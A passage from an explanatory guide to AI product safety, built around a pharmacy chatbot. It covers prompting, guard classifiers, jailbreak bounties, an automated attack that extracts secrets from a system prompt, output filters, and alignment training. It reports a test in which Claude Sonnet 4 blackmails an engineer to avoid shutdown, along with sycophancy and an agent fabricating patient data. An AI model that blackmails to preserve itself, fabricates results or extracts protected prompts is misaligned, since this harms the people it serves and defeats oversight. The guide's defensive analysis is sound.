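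In practice, a prompt usually holds a handful of examples while fine-tuning can use thousands, and fine-tuning then tends to perform clearly better. Frydman-Gani and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 1,477 annotated notes. In *LAMUS*, Wang, Pobbathi and Chen (2026) fine-tuned a model on 2,585 sentences from court opinions, training it to label each sentence as fact, issue, rule, analysis, conclusion or other.

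| Task and measure | Model | No examples | Examples in prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric symptoms (F1, where 1 is perfect) | Mistral-small | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Psychiatric symptoms (F1) | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Psychiatric symptoms (F1) | Mistral-nemo | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| Role of a sentence in a court opinion (accuracy) | Llama-3-8B | 65.4% | 45.8% | 85.3% |

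Examples helped nine of the 11 models in the psychiatric study. Even with examples, none of them did as well as an older program that searched for listed phrases and scored 0.85 on the 88 symptoms it covered.

The legal result is more surprising because examples made Llama-3-8B much worse. It did far better when asked to justify each label, scoring 75.9%. But Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.4% with every kind of prompt, well below the roughly 17% expected from guessing randomly among six labels. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to problems parsing the answers. Similar problems may explain some of the drop in the other models' scores when examples were added.

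Šuppa and Kopčan made a fairer comparison by giving each method the same 500 labelled items, plus a further set for choosing between versions. Across 13 tasks, optimised prompts closed a median 72% of the gap between a bare prompt and the original paper's method. Fine-tuning the open model Qwen3.8-27B closed 97%, and fine-tuning smaller models closed 59%. The 72% is not due to examples alone, because the program also rewrote the questions and fitted a small statistical model to the answers.

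In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) found that Gemma 2, a general-purpose model, given a short few-shot prompt, filtered harmful requests better than open guard models built for the task. Their tests allowed a 15% false positive rate.

### Do reasoning models still need examples?

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and some developers have suggested that examples hinder them. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that few-shot prompts lowered the performance of its reasoning model R1. *Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models* (2025) attributes this to R1 relying too heavily on the examples and failing to generalise beyond them.

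Some later results agree. *Absurd World* (2026) tests reasoning in scenarios that alter the rules of the real world. An updated version of R1 answered every question correctly without examples, but only 88% to 98% with them, depending on the scenario. Most of the other models also lost accuracy, including ones that don't reason at length. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that eight retrieved examples mostly left strong models' accuracy unchanged or slightly lower, and concluded that the examples mainly helped align the format of the output.

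Examples helped R1 a great deal on a different kind of task, rating Amazon reviews on a five-level scale. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its accuracy rose from 76.8% with no examples to 91.3% with 30. A logic puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, so an example adds little and may distract. But a model can't work out by reasoning alone where other people draw the line between four stars and five. This difference probably explains most of the disagreement between the results, but not all of it. Labelling sentences in court opinions also depends on convention, yet in tests by Wang and colleagues, the reasoning model Qwen3-Thinking fell from 56.1% to 49.3% when it was given examples.

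Newer models seem to use examples better when they reason. Nguyen and colleagues asked six models to predict the next number in a series and gave them a written hint about the average. They then warned three of the models that the hint had a 10% chance of being wrong. An ideal predictor would check the hint against the numbers, which would make the hint worth five examples. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 gained that much from it with reasoning on, but only about one example's worth with reasoning off. This was a small artificial task, but in *CL-bench* (2026), more reasoning effort also helped most of nine frontier models learn from material in their prompts.

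Whether to include examples therefore depends more on the question than on the model. The medicines service's escalation line is a convention that the pharmacy chain has to set, so a reasoning model cannot deduce it. The legal research assistant may need no examples to analyse a statute, but one could still help it learn the firm's memo format. The Decoder's *Boomer prompts don't work with its new reasoning models, OpenAI says* reports that OpenAI advised users of its early reasoning models to start without examples and add them as needed. That seems sensible for newer models too.

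### Imitation, privacy and bad examples

A model can learn the wrong thing from examples that are all correct. Qiu and colleagues gave models 32 sentences labelled as positive or negative and asked them to label another. They then rewrote some of the examples so that a negation reversed the meaning, such as changing "I can say" that a film is wonderful to "I can't say" that it is, and corrected the labels to match. Although the prompt still stated the task, accuracy on ordinary sentences fell, in some cases below the accuracy with no examples. The models had apparently learned the reversal as part of the task. The drop was largest in smaller models and grew with the share of rewritten examples.

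The pharmacy chain could run into this if its staff wrote all the examples in tidy sentences with every drug name spelled correctly, because patients don't write like that. Real questions from past conversations would match patients' style better, but they contain health details that would go to the model's developer with every request, and the model might repeat one patient's details to another.

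Invented cases avoid the privacy problem if someone checks them. Frydman-Gani and colleagues had a model write artificial clinical notes around short symptom phrases they had already reviewed for identifying information. Mistral-small scored 0.79 after fine-tuning on these notes and 0.86 after fine-tuning on real ones. Its first score with invented notes was only 0.49, because they mentioned many extra symptoms that nobody had labelled. The same mistake is easy to make in a prompt, where an invented patient may mention in passing a symptom that should change the desired answer.

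Research in 2025 found that bad examples on one narrow subject can worsen a model's answers on unrelated subjects, much as bad behaviour can spread after fine-tuning. The effect is not reliable. *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, a forum post, describes broad changes in behaviour from narrow examples, but three of its datasets, on German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, did not produce them. A library that automatically takes in past conversations carries the most risk, because the model could imitate one careless answer about a dose in many later answers. A pharmacist should approve each example before it is added.

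## Checks outside the model: classifiers and fixed rules

Guard classifiers and fixed checks run as separate programs, so they can block an answer that the model has already written. Instructions and examples can't, because they only change what the model is likely to write. Unlike fixed checks, classifiers can judge meaning, but they make mistakes.

### From a written policy to a decision

Suppose the pharmacy chain wants the medicines service to answer patients who ask about safe doses but not to help anyone poison a relative.

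The team starts with a written policy that lists what to block and what to allow. For example, it blocks "help with choosing a drug to harm someone" and allows "the largest safe daily dose of a medicine". Researchers at Anthropic call such a document a constitution. The chemical weapons example in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) restricts acquiring and purifying certain chemicals but permits listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. The researchers consider the permitted list essential for limiting false refusals, because it teaches the classifier where the boundary lies.

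The classifier then needs many correctly labeled texts to train on. Pharmacists could label real questions, but harmful ones are rare and patients' questions are private. Sharma and colleagues generated most of their data instead. A model without safety training wrote requests and answers for every category in the constitution. Other programs translated and paraphrased them to add variety, and contractors supplied ordinary harmless requests. If the policy changes, the team can edit the constitution, generate new data and train again.

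The trained classifier gives each text a score, usually between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 may mean a less than 90% chance of harm. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) cites earlier research in which neural networks were systematically overconfident. A team can correct much of this overconfidence by comparing scores with outcomes on test data and rescaling the scores.

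The *threshold* is the score at which the product acts, so lowering it makes the classifier stricter. One way to choose it is to run the classifier on ordinary conversations and see how many it flags. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set several of their thresholds so that a classifier would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

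When a score passes the threshold, the product can block the text, ask the model to rewrite its answer, or send the case to a person. It can also use two thresholds. The medicines service might block anything above 0.95 and send anything between 0.6 and 0.95 to a pharmacist. A patient who asked an ambiguous question about paracetamol would wait a few minutes for dosage advice instead of getting only a helpline number.

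### Checking the request, the answer or both

A check on the request runs before the model writes anything, so blocking a request uses very little compute. But it can't detect errors in the answer. For example, "Can I take ibuprofen?" is a harmless question, but the answer may leave out the bleeding risk.

A check on the finished answer can detect that omission, but it delays the answer, which many chat services otherwise show as the model produces it. A streaming check avoids the delay by scoring the answer as it grows and stopping it when the score gets too high.

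Sharma and colleagues trained their streaming classifier to estimate, after every token (a word or piece of a word), whether the complete answer would turn out to be harmful. Let $y$ be 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and let $p_t$ be the classifier's estimate after $t$ of the answer's $T$ tokens. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\, y \log p_t + (1-y)\log(1-p_t) \,\big].$$

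The sum penalises every estimate that is far from the correct label, including early ones, so the classifier learns to predict the label before the answer is complete. The other term keeps the classifier good at predicting text, and $\lambda$ sets that term's weight.

The product stops at the first token whose estimate exceeds the threshold, so one odd word can cut off a harmless answer. This is more likely in a long answer, which contains more words that could trigger a stop. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this problem in some of their classifiers by averaging the scores of several consecutive tokens during training.

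Streaming is probably a poor choice for the medicines service. A classifier can't tell that a warning is missing until the answer is complete, and stopping partway can itself be dangerous. For example, the patient might have read "take the missed tablet now" when the next words would have been "unless you haven't eaten". A delay of a few seconds is a small problem by comparison.

Some answers can't be judged without the question. "Twelve should be enough" could refer to tablets for a holiday or tablets for an overdose. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced separate checks on the request and the answer with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the two together. They paid testers to look for serious vulnerabilities, defined as single attacks that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the separate checks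 and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, roughly half the rate, though the comparison rests on only 15 vulnerabilities. The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run.

### Anthropic's classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic built these classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers worried most about a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a subject. Someone without expertise would need many correct answers to build a weapon, so a strategy that works on nearly every question is more dangerous than one that works only once.

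In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues reported a test of an early version. They invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. After more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody had got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. This version also refused far too many harmless requests to be practical.

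One tester appeared to succeed because of an error in the surrounding software. The classifier flagged the harmful answers correctly, but the error let the product send up to 128 more tokens after each flag. A team that tests only the classifier would not find such an error.

A later version of the classifiers was more practical. In automated tests, a model with these classifiers refused over 95% of attacks that the researchers had kept out of the training data, compared with 14% without them. They raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, participants in a bug bounty programme eventually found one universal jailbreak.

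The successor, from January 2026, is much cheaper because it doesn't run an expensive classifier on everything. Cunningham and colleagues first tried a *cascade*, in which a small classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The small classifier cost about a third as much as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic. The average cost was therefore

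$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.1 \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

of the cost of running the large classifier every time. The small classifier can afford many false alarms, since a flag leads only to a second look. With a cheaper large classifier and other engineering improvements, the cascade needed 5.4 times less computing than the exchange classifier.

The final system replaced the small classifier with a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to numbers that the guarded model already computes as it writes. The probe adds almost no computation, but it requires access to those internal numbers, so the pharmacy chain could not build one for a model it reaches only through an API.

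| | January 2025 version | January 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Result against attacks | Refused over 95% of held-out attacks (14% without classifiers) | No universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours of testing |
| Effect on real traffic | 0.38 percentage points more refusals | Flagged 0.05% of traffic |
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |

The results against attacks come from different tests, so they can't be used to measure how much safer the new version is. The 0.05% counts all flagged requests, including any flagged correctly, in a trial where the classifiers ran on real traffic without blocking anything. Cunningham and colleagues report that the final system needs over 40 times less computing than their exchange classifier, but they don't use the 2025 version as the baseline for that figure. The figures are still consistent, since increasing the 23.7% overhead by 50% and dividing by 40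 gives about 0.9%.

Failing to find a universal jailbreak doesn't prove that none exists. Testers in the paid programme found none against the cascade either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The pharmacy chain also shouldn't expect these classifiers to catch a wrong dose, because Anthropic trained them on a policy about weapons.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

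A classifier that catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless ones sounds accurate. Whether its flags are reliable depends on how common harmful requests are. Let $p$ be the share of requests that are harmful, $s$ the share of harmful requests that the classifier flags, and $f$ the share of harmless requests that it flags by mistake. Then the share of flagged requests that are really harmful is

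$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}.$$

Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and the medicines service receives 100,000 requests. The classifier flags 95 of the 100 harmful requests and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged requests, about 9%, are harmful. If the service blocks every flagged request, it turns away more than ten patients with ordinary questions for every harmful request it stops.

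Catching more harmful requests hardly changes this. Even if the classifier caught all 100, they would make up only 9.1% of its flags. Reducing false alarms helps far more. With a false alarm rate of 0.05%, the classifier would flag about 50 harmless requests, and roughly two thirds of its flags would be correct. If only 1 request in 10,000 were harmful, fewer than 1% of the original classifier's flags would be correct.

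The calculation also shows why a cascade can work well. The second classifier checks only the flagged group, where 9% of requests are harmful instead of 0.1%, so a much larger share of its flags should be correct. If it had the same accuracy as the first classifier and their mistakes were unrelated, both would flag about 90 harmful requests and 10 harmless ones. But a cascade blocks a request only if both classifiers flag it, so the number of harmful requests that get through rises from 5 to about 10.

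Having a pharmacist review every flag avoids turning patients away, but at five minutes each, 1,094 flags would take 91 hours. More than nine in ten of the flags would be false alarms, and a pharmacist who has dismissed dozens in a row may also dismiss a correct one.

Published scores often hide this problem because they commonly measure how well a classifier ranks harmful texts above harmless ones across all thresholds. Akinrele and Gowda argue that a product operates at one threshold, with a strict limit on false alarms, and that a detector with a good overall ranking can do badly there. In their tests of detectors for prompt injection, neural language models did best overall, though not in every test, and a simpler method based on word patterns was competitive on harmless prompts that resembled attacks. The pharmacy chain would learn more from counting false alarms on a few thousand of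 its own patients' questions than from any published ranking.

### Small classifiers and general models as judges

A guard can be a small model trained only to apply labels, or a large general model that receives the policy in its prompt and acts as a judge. The small model is fast and cheap to run, but it needs training data and must be retrained when the policy changes. With a judge, the team can edit the prompt instead.

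Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, compared the two approaches. They trained models with 400 million parameters on about 29,000 labelled prompts, using eight combinations of model design and training method. The judge was Ministral 3 8B, a general model about twenty times larger, which they used without extra training. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of unsafe prompts that the guard flags and the share of safe prompts that it lets through. A guard that guesses at random would score 50%.

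| Test | Small trained classifiers | General model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts like the training data (balanced accuracy) | 78.0–84.6% | 76.8–78.9% |
| Artificial adversarial prompts (balanced accuracy) | 54.5–69.6% | 73.2–77.9% |
| Harmless prompts that look harmful (share flagged) | 27.1–66.0% | 2.0–2.6% |
| Toxic prompts (share flagged) | 72.4–93.0% | 93.1–94.7% |

The small classifiers did as well as the judge or better on familiar prompts, but far worse on harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. Pharmacies routinely get questions about overdoses, injections and drug combinations, many of which look harmful out of context.

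A different threshold would not have solved this, because the small classifiers were worse than the judge at ranking unsafe prompts above safe ones on the unfamiliar tests, and moving the threshold doesn't change the ranking. When Alderete and colleagues set the thresholds so that the classifiers caught the same share of toxic prompts as the judge, the classifiers flagged 11 to 33 times as many harmless prompts that resembled toxic ones as the judge did.

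The small classifiers also lost between 8 and 23 percentage points of accuracy when prompts were in capital letters, although capitals don't change what a patient means. A team could convert all text to lower case before scoring it, but would still need to test the classifiers on misspellings, slang and other features of how its patients write.

Training one version to give a one-sentence reason after each verdict cut the share of look-alikes it flagged from 66.0% to 29.1%. The reason came too late to affect the verdict, so the benefit must have come from training. Training with a meaningless sentence of the same length did not improve accuracy on familiar prompts.

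The judge had advantages besides being general. It was much larger, and its original training data may have included the test prompts. But the result agrees with McKenzie and colleagues' comparison of a prompted general model with specialised guards. A cascade could combine the strengths of both kinds of guard by having a small classifier screen everything and a judge review what it flags. The judge would correct many false alarms, but it could not catch harmful requests that the classifier had missed.

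### Long documents and conversations

Developers train and test most guard classifiers on short texts, but a contract at the law firm may run to 30,000 words. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) measured the effect of text length on 15 guard models, counting different settings of the same model separately. It did this by placing short passages with known labels inside neutral Wikipedia text.

The guards detected an average of 76% of unsafe passages when the text totaled about 250 words, but 25% when it totaled about 32,000. The most robust, gpt-oss-safeguard, fell from 84% to 69%, while WildGuard fell from 86% to 0.1%. WildGuard's result is partly a formatting failure, because 40% of its outputs at the longest length contained no readable verdict and the researchers counted these as errors. A product needs a rule for unreadable verdicts, because if its code lets those passages through, the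 guard fails without anyone noticing.

The share of safe passages that the guards correctly allowed fell by only 1.3 percentage points on average. A team that monitored only complaints about false refusals would therefore not notice that its guard had stopped working on long documents.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether length itself was the problem by filling texts of the same length with nothing but copies of the unsafe passage. Detection fell much less, from 85% to 68%. Most of the original drop therefore happened because the unsafe passage made up a shrinking share of the text. Inside six of the models, the weight given to the unsafe passage when forming the verdict fell by a factor of three to five.

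Long conversations have the same effect. When the surrounding text came from real chats instead of Wikipedia, average detection by these six models dropped from 69% to 27%. If the guard reads the whole history each time, a patient who has used the medicines service for months in a single conversation may have far weaker protection than one who has just opened it.

The simplest remedy is to cut the text into chunks of a few hundred words, check each one separately and flag the whole text if any chunk is flagged. This raised the six models' scores by an average of 22 percentage points across five sets of tests. Models that already handled long texts well gained almost nothing.

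Checking in chunks costs more computing and gives the guard many more opportunities for a false alarm. A contract of 32,768 words makes 64 chunks of 512 words. If the guard wrongly flagged 1% of chunks at random, it would flag

$$1 - 0.99^{64} \approx 47\%$$

of harmless contracts. In practice the damage was smaller, since three of the five sets of tests included safe texts and used a score that falls when false alarms rise, and the average score on each still improved. Chunks can also separate facts that belong together. If a patient mentions warfarin at the start of a conversation and ibuprofen at the end, no single chunk contains the interaction.

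### Fine-tuning the guard

A team whose guard model flags too many questions about medicines might fine-tune it on ordinary pharmacy conversations. The fine-tuning can damage the guard model even if every conversation is harmless. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 general instructions and answers unrelated to safety.

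IBM's Granite Guardian refused 85% of harmful prompts before this training and none afterwards. Its outputs became incoherent rather than harmful, so a product would no longer have received a usable verdict. WildGuard deteriorated less, with the share of successful attacks rising from 9.2% to 17.1% across four standard sets of harmful prompts.

The Granite Guardian result is less precise than it looks, because it rests on 20 prompts and a program that searched for key phrases. The measure is also a poor fit for guard models, which are meant to label text rather than decline requests. By this measure, the original Llama Guard refused only 5% of harmful prompts. After fine-tuning, it refused 15%, or two more prompts, but it also complied with 10% instead of 5%, or one more prompt.

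Hossain and colleagues attribute the damage to changes in the numbers a guard uses internally to represent text. These numbers differ between harmful and harmless texts, and ordinary fine-tuning can erase that difference because nothing in the training preserves it. When they added a penalty for changing the relevant numbers, Granite Guardian kept most of its refusals, at 75%, and the rate of successful attacks on WildGuard fell to 3.6%, lower than before any fine-tuning.

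A pharmacy chain without the expertise for such methods could leave the guard unchanged and raise the threshold, or have a judge review the flags. If it does fine-tune the guard, it should include harmful examples in the training data and rerun all the safety tests, because good results on pharmacy questions would not show whether fine-tuning had damaged the guard.

### An output checker in a simulated clinic

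Guards can also look for false statements. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenManus, an AI agent running on Meta's Llama 4, as the doctor in simulated consultations. The agent had to reach a diagnosis by asking questions and ordering tests, but it often made up answers the patient had never given or results for tests it had never ordered.

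Llama 4 was also used to check the agent's output and remove fabrications before they reached the conversation. People then compared the agent's reasoning with the patients' records. In 214 cases based on medical exam questions, the agent produced 728 fabrications, and the checker blocked 532 of them (73%). The other 196 affected 149 of the cases. Because the agent produced more than three fabrications per case on average, blocking almost three quarters of them still left at least one in most cases.

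The study's headline figure is that safeguards dealt with 89.9% of the original agent's fabrications. That figure combines the effect of the checker with those of a better prompt, worked examples and encouragement to use tools. The better prompt and examples reduced fabrications in the exam cases from 728 to 512, and the checker then blocked 78% of those that remained. Much of the total improvement therefore came from the prompt, and 89.9% considerably overstates the checker's own effect.

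Liu and colleagues classed every fabrication that got past the checker as having an "impact on diagnosis", but found no significant difference in accuracy between cases with and without such fabrications. They suggest that a fabrication may sometimes have prompted the agent to gather more information. This finding offers little reassurance for use in a real clinic, because the best version of the agent diagnosed only 60% of the exam cases correctly, and an invented test result in a patient's notes could mislead the next doctor even if the diagnosis was right.

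Ordinary code can detect some of these errors without a language model. For example, if the agent mentions a potassium level, code can check whether the record contains a potassium test and whether the numbers match.

### What fixed checks can guarantee

A fixed check applies the same rule to the same text in the same way every time. For the medicines service, the interaction check could work as follows:

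1. Find every medicine named in the patient's record, the question and the draft answer.
2. Look up each pair in the interaction table.
3. For each listed pair, search the draft for both names and the required warning.
4. If anything is missing, send the draft back to the model with a note of what to add.
5. If the second draft fails too, escalate to a pharmacist.

No wording in the patient's question can make this code skip step 3. But the check will still pass an answer that contains the required warning and gives terrible advice about something else.

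*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed output filter, which blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt, with other defences. The researchers put three secret codes in the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro, turned off the model's own safety filters, and had an automated attacker try to extract the codes. The attacker revised its requests based on the model's replies, for up to 500 rounds of ten attempts.

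Every defence without the output filter eventually gave way:

| Defence | Round in which the attacker obtained the secrets |
|---|---|
| Screening requests with text patterns and a language model | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Stating that the system prompt has priority | 247 |
| Security rules at both the start and the end of the prompt | 277 |
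| Output filter | Never, in 500 rounds |

Deep and colleagues then tested the filter alone and with the other defences, and recorded no leaks in 15,000 attempts. They describe six runs of 5,000 attempts, which would make 30,000, so the exact total is unclear. They argue convincingly that the filter works because it only has to match a few known strings in the reply, whereas recognising every attack in advance is very hard because people can phrase a request in endless ways.

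The experiment shows that the filter reliably blocks exact copies of a secret, whatever method the attacker uses. The count of zero leaks is less impressive than it appears, though, because the researchers also detected leaks by searching for exact text. A reply that revealed a secret in altered form would have passed the filter and counted as safe. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a model that checks for meaning. Some of them work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends its products.

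The experiment also included only attacks, so it couldn't measure false refusals. A filter on the whole system prompt could cause many false refusals in the medicines service. The interaction rule requires the model to send patients to a pharmacist before they take a new medicine. A correct answer might repeat the rule's wording, and the filter would then block it. It would be safer to filter only for secrets, and safer still to keep them out of the prompt.

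### Giving explicit rules a veto

In medicine, explicit logic can encode the criteria for a diagnosis or the stages of a cancer, as well as search for text. *Neuro-symbolic LLM Integration in Clinical Medicine* (Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 clinical systems that combine a language model with such logic, and groups them by how much control the logic has over the answer.

| Role of the explicit logic | Median improvement over the comparison system |
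|---|---|
| Processes the model's output without checking it | 9% |
| Supplies rules for the model to follow | 16% |
| Retrieves structured facts for the model to use | 26% |
| Checks the answer and can reject it | 40% |

In the systems with a veto, the model writes an answer and the logic tests it. If the answer breaks a rule, the model receives a list of the errors and tries again. After a set number of failures, the system gives no answer, and a person can take over. One such system for diagnosing sleep disorders was right 99.5% of the time, compared with 82.6% for a language model that reasoned step by step without the logic.

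It makes sense that a veto would be more effective than advice, because the model can disregard a rule in its prompt. But the percentages are weak evidence that it is. They come from 14 studies with different tasks, measures and comparison systems, and the improvement among systems with a veto ranged from 5% to 60%. The review is also inconsistent about study quality, rating all 21 studies at high risk of bias in its text but only six in its table.

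A veto can be slow and expensive. Gorenshtein and colleagues report delays of 2 to 88 seconds, and one system cost 100 times as much to run. Experts also spent 18 months encoding the staging rules for one cancer system. A patient might accept a ten-second wait for an answer about warfarin, but probably not for the pharmacy's opening hours. The review therefore suggests cheap checks for most requests and the full loop for high-risk ones.

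Simple rules can also save money when they run before the model. In one study of almost 200,000 items of primary care data, 99 rules filtered out text irrelevant to statins, a group of cholesterol drugs. This cut the number of calls to GPT-4o by 70% without losing any relevant text.

The most common weakness was outdated knowledge, reported in eight of the 21 studies. In seven studies, systems had trouble matching ordinary language to formal terms. One could not interpret "liver gunk". In six studies, the logic failed to catch false statements, including a claim that exercise causes sepsis.

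Failed matches are especially risky in the medicines service. If a patient writes "my blood thinner" or misspells warfarin, the code may find no listed pair and let the answer through, as it would for two medicines that are safe together. The team can prevent this by giving the check three possible results: interaction found, no interaction, and medicine not recognised. If the medicine is not recognised, the service should ask the patient for the name on the packet before it answers.

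## Behaviour trained into the model

Trained behaviour is present in every conversation, even when the system prompt contains nothing relevant and no classifier raises a flag. Most of a model's judgement in unexpected cases comes from training. A product team has less control over this layer than over any other.

### Three ways to train behaviour

Developers begin with a *base model*, which has learned to predict the next token from a huge collection of text. If a patient asks it a question, it may reply with more questions, because many web pages list several questions in a row. Developers turn the model into an assistant with further training, usually by combining three methods.

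The simplest is imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning. Pharmacists write or approve good answers to sample questions, and training makes those answers more probable. For a question $x$ and an approved answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

This sum is small when the model would have predicted each token of the approved answer. The formula weights every token equally, although the "4" in "no more than 4 grams a day" matters far more to the patient than the "Hello" at the start. The model is also trained only on good answers, so it gets no direct signal about which mistakes are dangerous.

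Reward training supplies that signal. In the classic version, people compare two answers to the same question, and a second model learns to give each answer a score $r$ that predicts their choices:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. The model in training then writes several answers to each question, the scoring model grades them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the original model, because otherwise training can produce strange text that scores well but that no one would like.

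People often like being agreed with, so rewarding a model for answers they prefer can teach it to flatter. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic, and changed the system prompt of the version that stayed in use. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that system prompts are easy to modify but affect a model's output less than training does. For GPT-5, the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was less common than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

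The third method uses a short document of principles to train the model. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. Developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of answers using the principles, and its choices replace many of the human ratings in reward training.

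OpenAI's *deliberative alignment*, from 2024, teaches a reasoning model to use a safety policy while it works on an answer. The developers put the policy in the prompt and have a model reason through requests with it. A grading model that can also see the policy selects the best results. The developers then remove the policy from the prompts and train the reasoning model on the selected requests, reasoning and answers, so it learns to recall the relevant parts of the policy without being shown them. Finally, they run a round of reward training with the same kind of grader.

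Anthropic and OpenAI both still use written principles. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, which is separate from the document used for its classifiers, moved away from a simple list of rules, according to Nolan's *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (2026). OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI teaches the spec through many varied examples of its principles in real situations, aiming to develop judgement that carries over to new ones.

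### Reasons compared with sample behaviour

Written principles can include reasons as well as rules. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether including reasons makes training more effective. The tests used fictional scenarios in which Claude Sonnet 4 works as an agent, has a strong goal and finds an unethical way to reach it. In one, it can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer over an affair. Across three kinds of scenario, the model behaved badly 22% of the time.

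| Further training | Bad behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which the assistant also reasons about its values | About 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much data | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas, with a tenth as much data as the first two sets | About 1% |

The small effect of the first dataset is surprising because every transcript showed the assistant resisting a temptation much like those in the test. To get the more reflective answers, the researchers gave the model that wrote the data instructions about honesty, uncertainty and respect for rules, then removed those instructions before training.

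The advice data worked best, although the assistant in it faced no temptation. Its quality depended heavily on a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, bad behaviour rose to 19%. The experiment shows that good conduct in the training data is not enough, but it doesn't isolate the effect of adding reasons, because the rewriting may also have improved the answers in other ways.

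Training on scenarios close to the test also made a good test score weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not receive it.

If a pharmacy chain fine-tuned a model on 500 approved answers about missed tablets, the model might do well on new questions about missed tablets but still tell a patient who hasn't eaten for two days to take their blood-sugar tablet now. If an approved answer explained that food matters because the tablet and fasting both lower blood sugar, the model could apply that explanation to vomiting or a skipped meal as well.

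### Cases that no rule foresaw

A patient writes that they are stopping their benzodiazepine, a sedative, this week. They don't want a doctor and only ask for calm films to watch. Stopping this medicine suddenly can cause seizures, but few product teams would write a safety rule for film recommendations.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues give this case as an example in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. A model with OpenAI's standard reward training recommended films. A model with a small amount of extra training data first warned about seizures and advised the patient to arrange a safe, gradual reduction with a doctor or pharmacist, then suggested films for someone already on a supervised plan.

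The extra data, described in June 2026, covered 15 traits, such as truthfulness and caution about risks, in 12 fields that included medicine and law. A language model wrote realistic conversations in which a good answer required judgement. For each conversation, it also wrote a *rubric*, a list of what the answer should do and avoid. These conversations replaced 5% of the standard reward training, and the comparison model received the same total amount of training.

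The model trained on the new data did better on 44 of 53 evaluations. Its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements were statistically significant. The model was significantly worse on three evaluations.

Three variations help to explain the result:

- When the extra conversations were all about health, the model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, including tests of deception and of cheating on programming tasks.
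- When the extra conversations left out health and science, the model improved about as much on health evaluations as it had with them.
- When the conversations stayed the same but the reward was for general helpfulness, none of ten representative evaluations improved significantly. With the original rubrics, seven did.

The benefit therefore came mainly from what the training rewarded, rather than from exposure to medical conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that training strengthens broad traits that affect behaviour in many fields. However, this explanation is limited by the low average correlation in their data between pairs of alignment evaluations, only about 0.1 across OpenAI's models. A model that does well on one test may therefore do poorly on another.

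### HealthBench and the model generations

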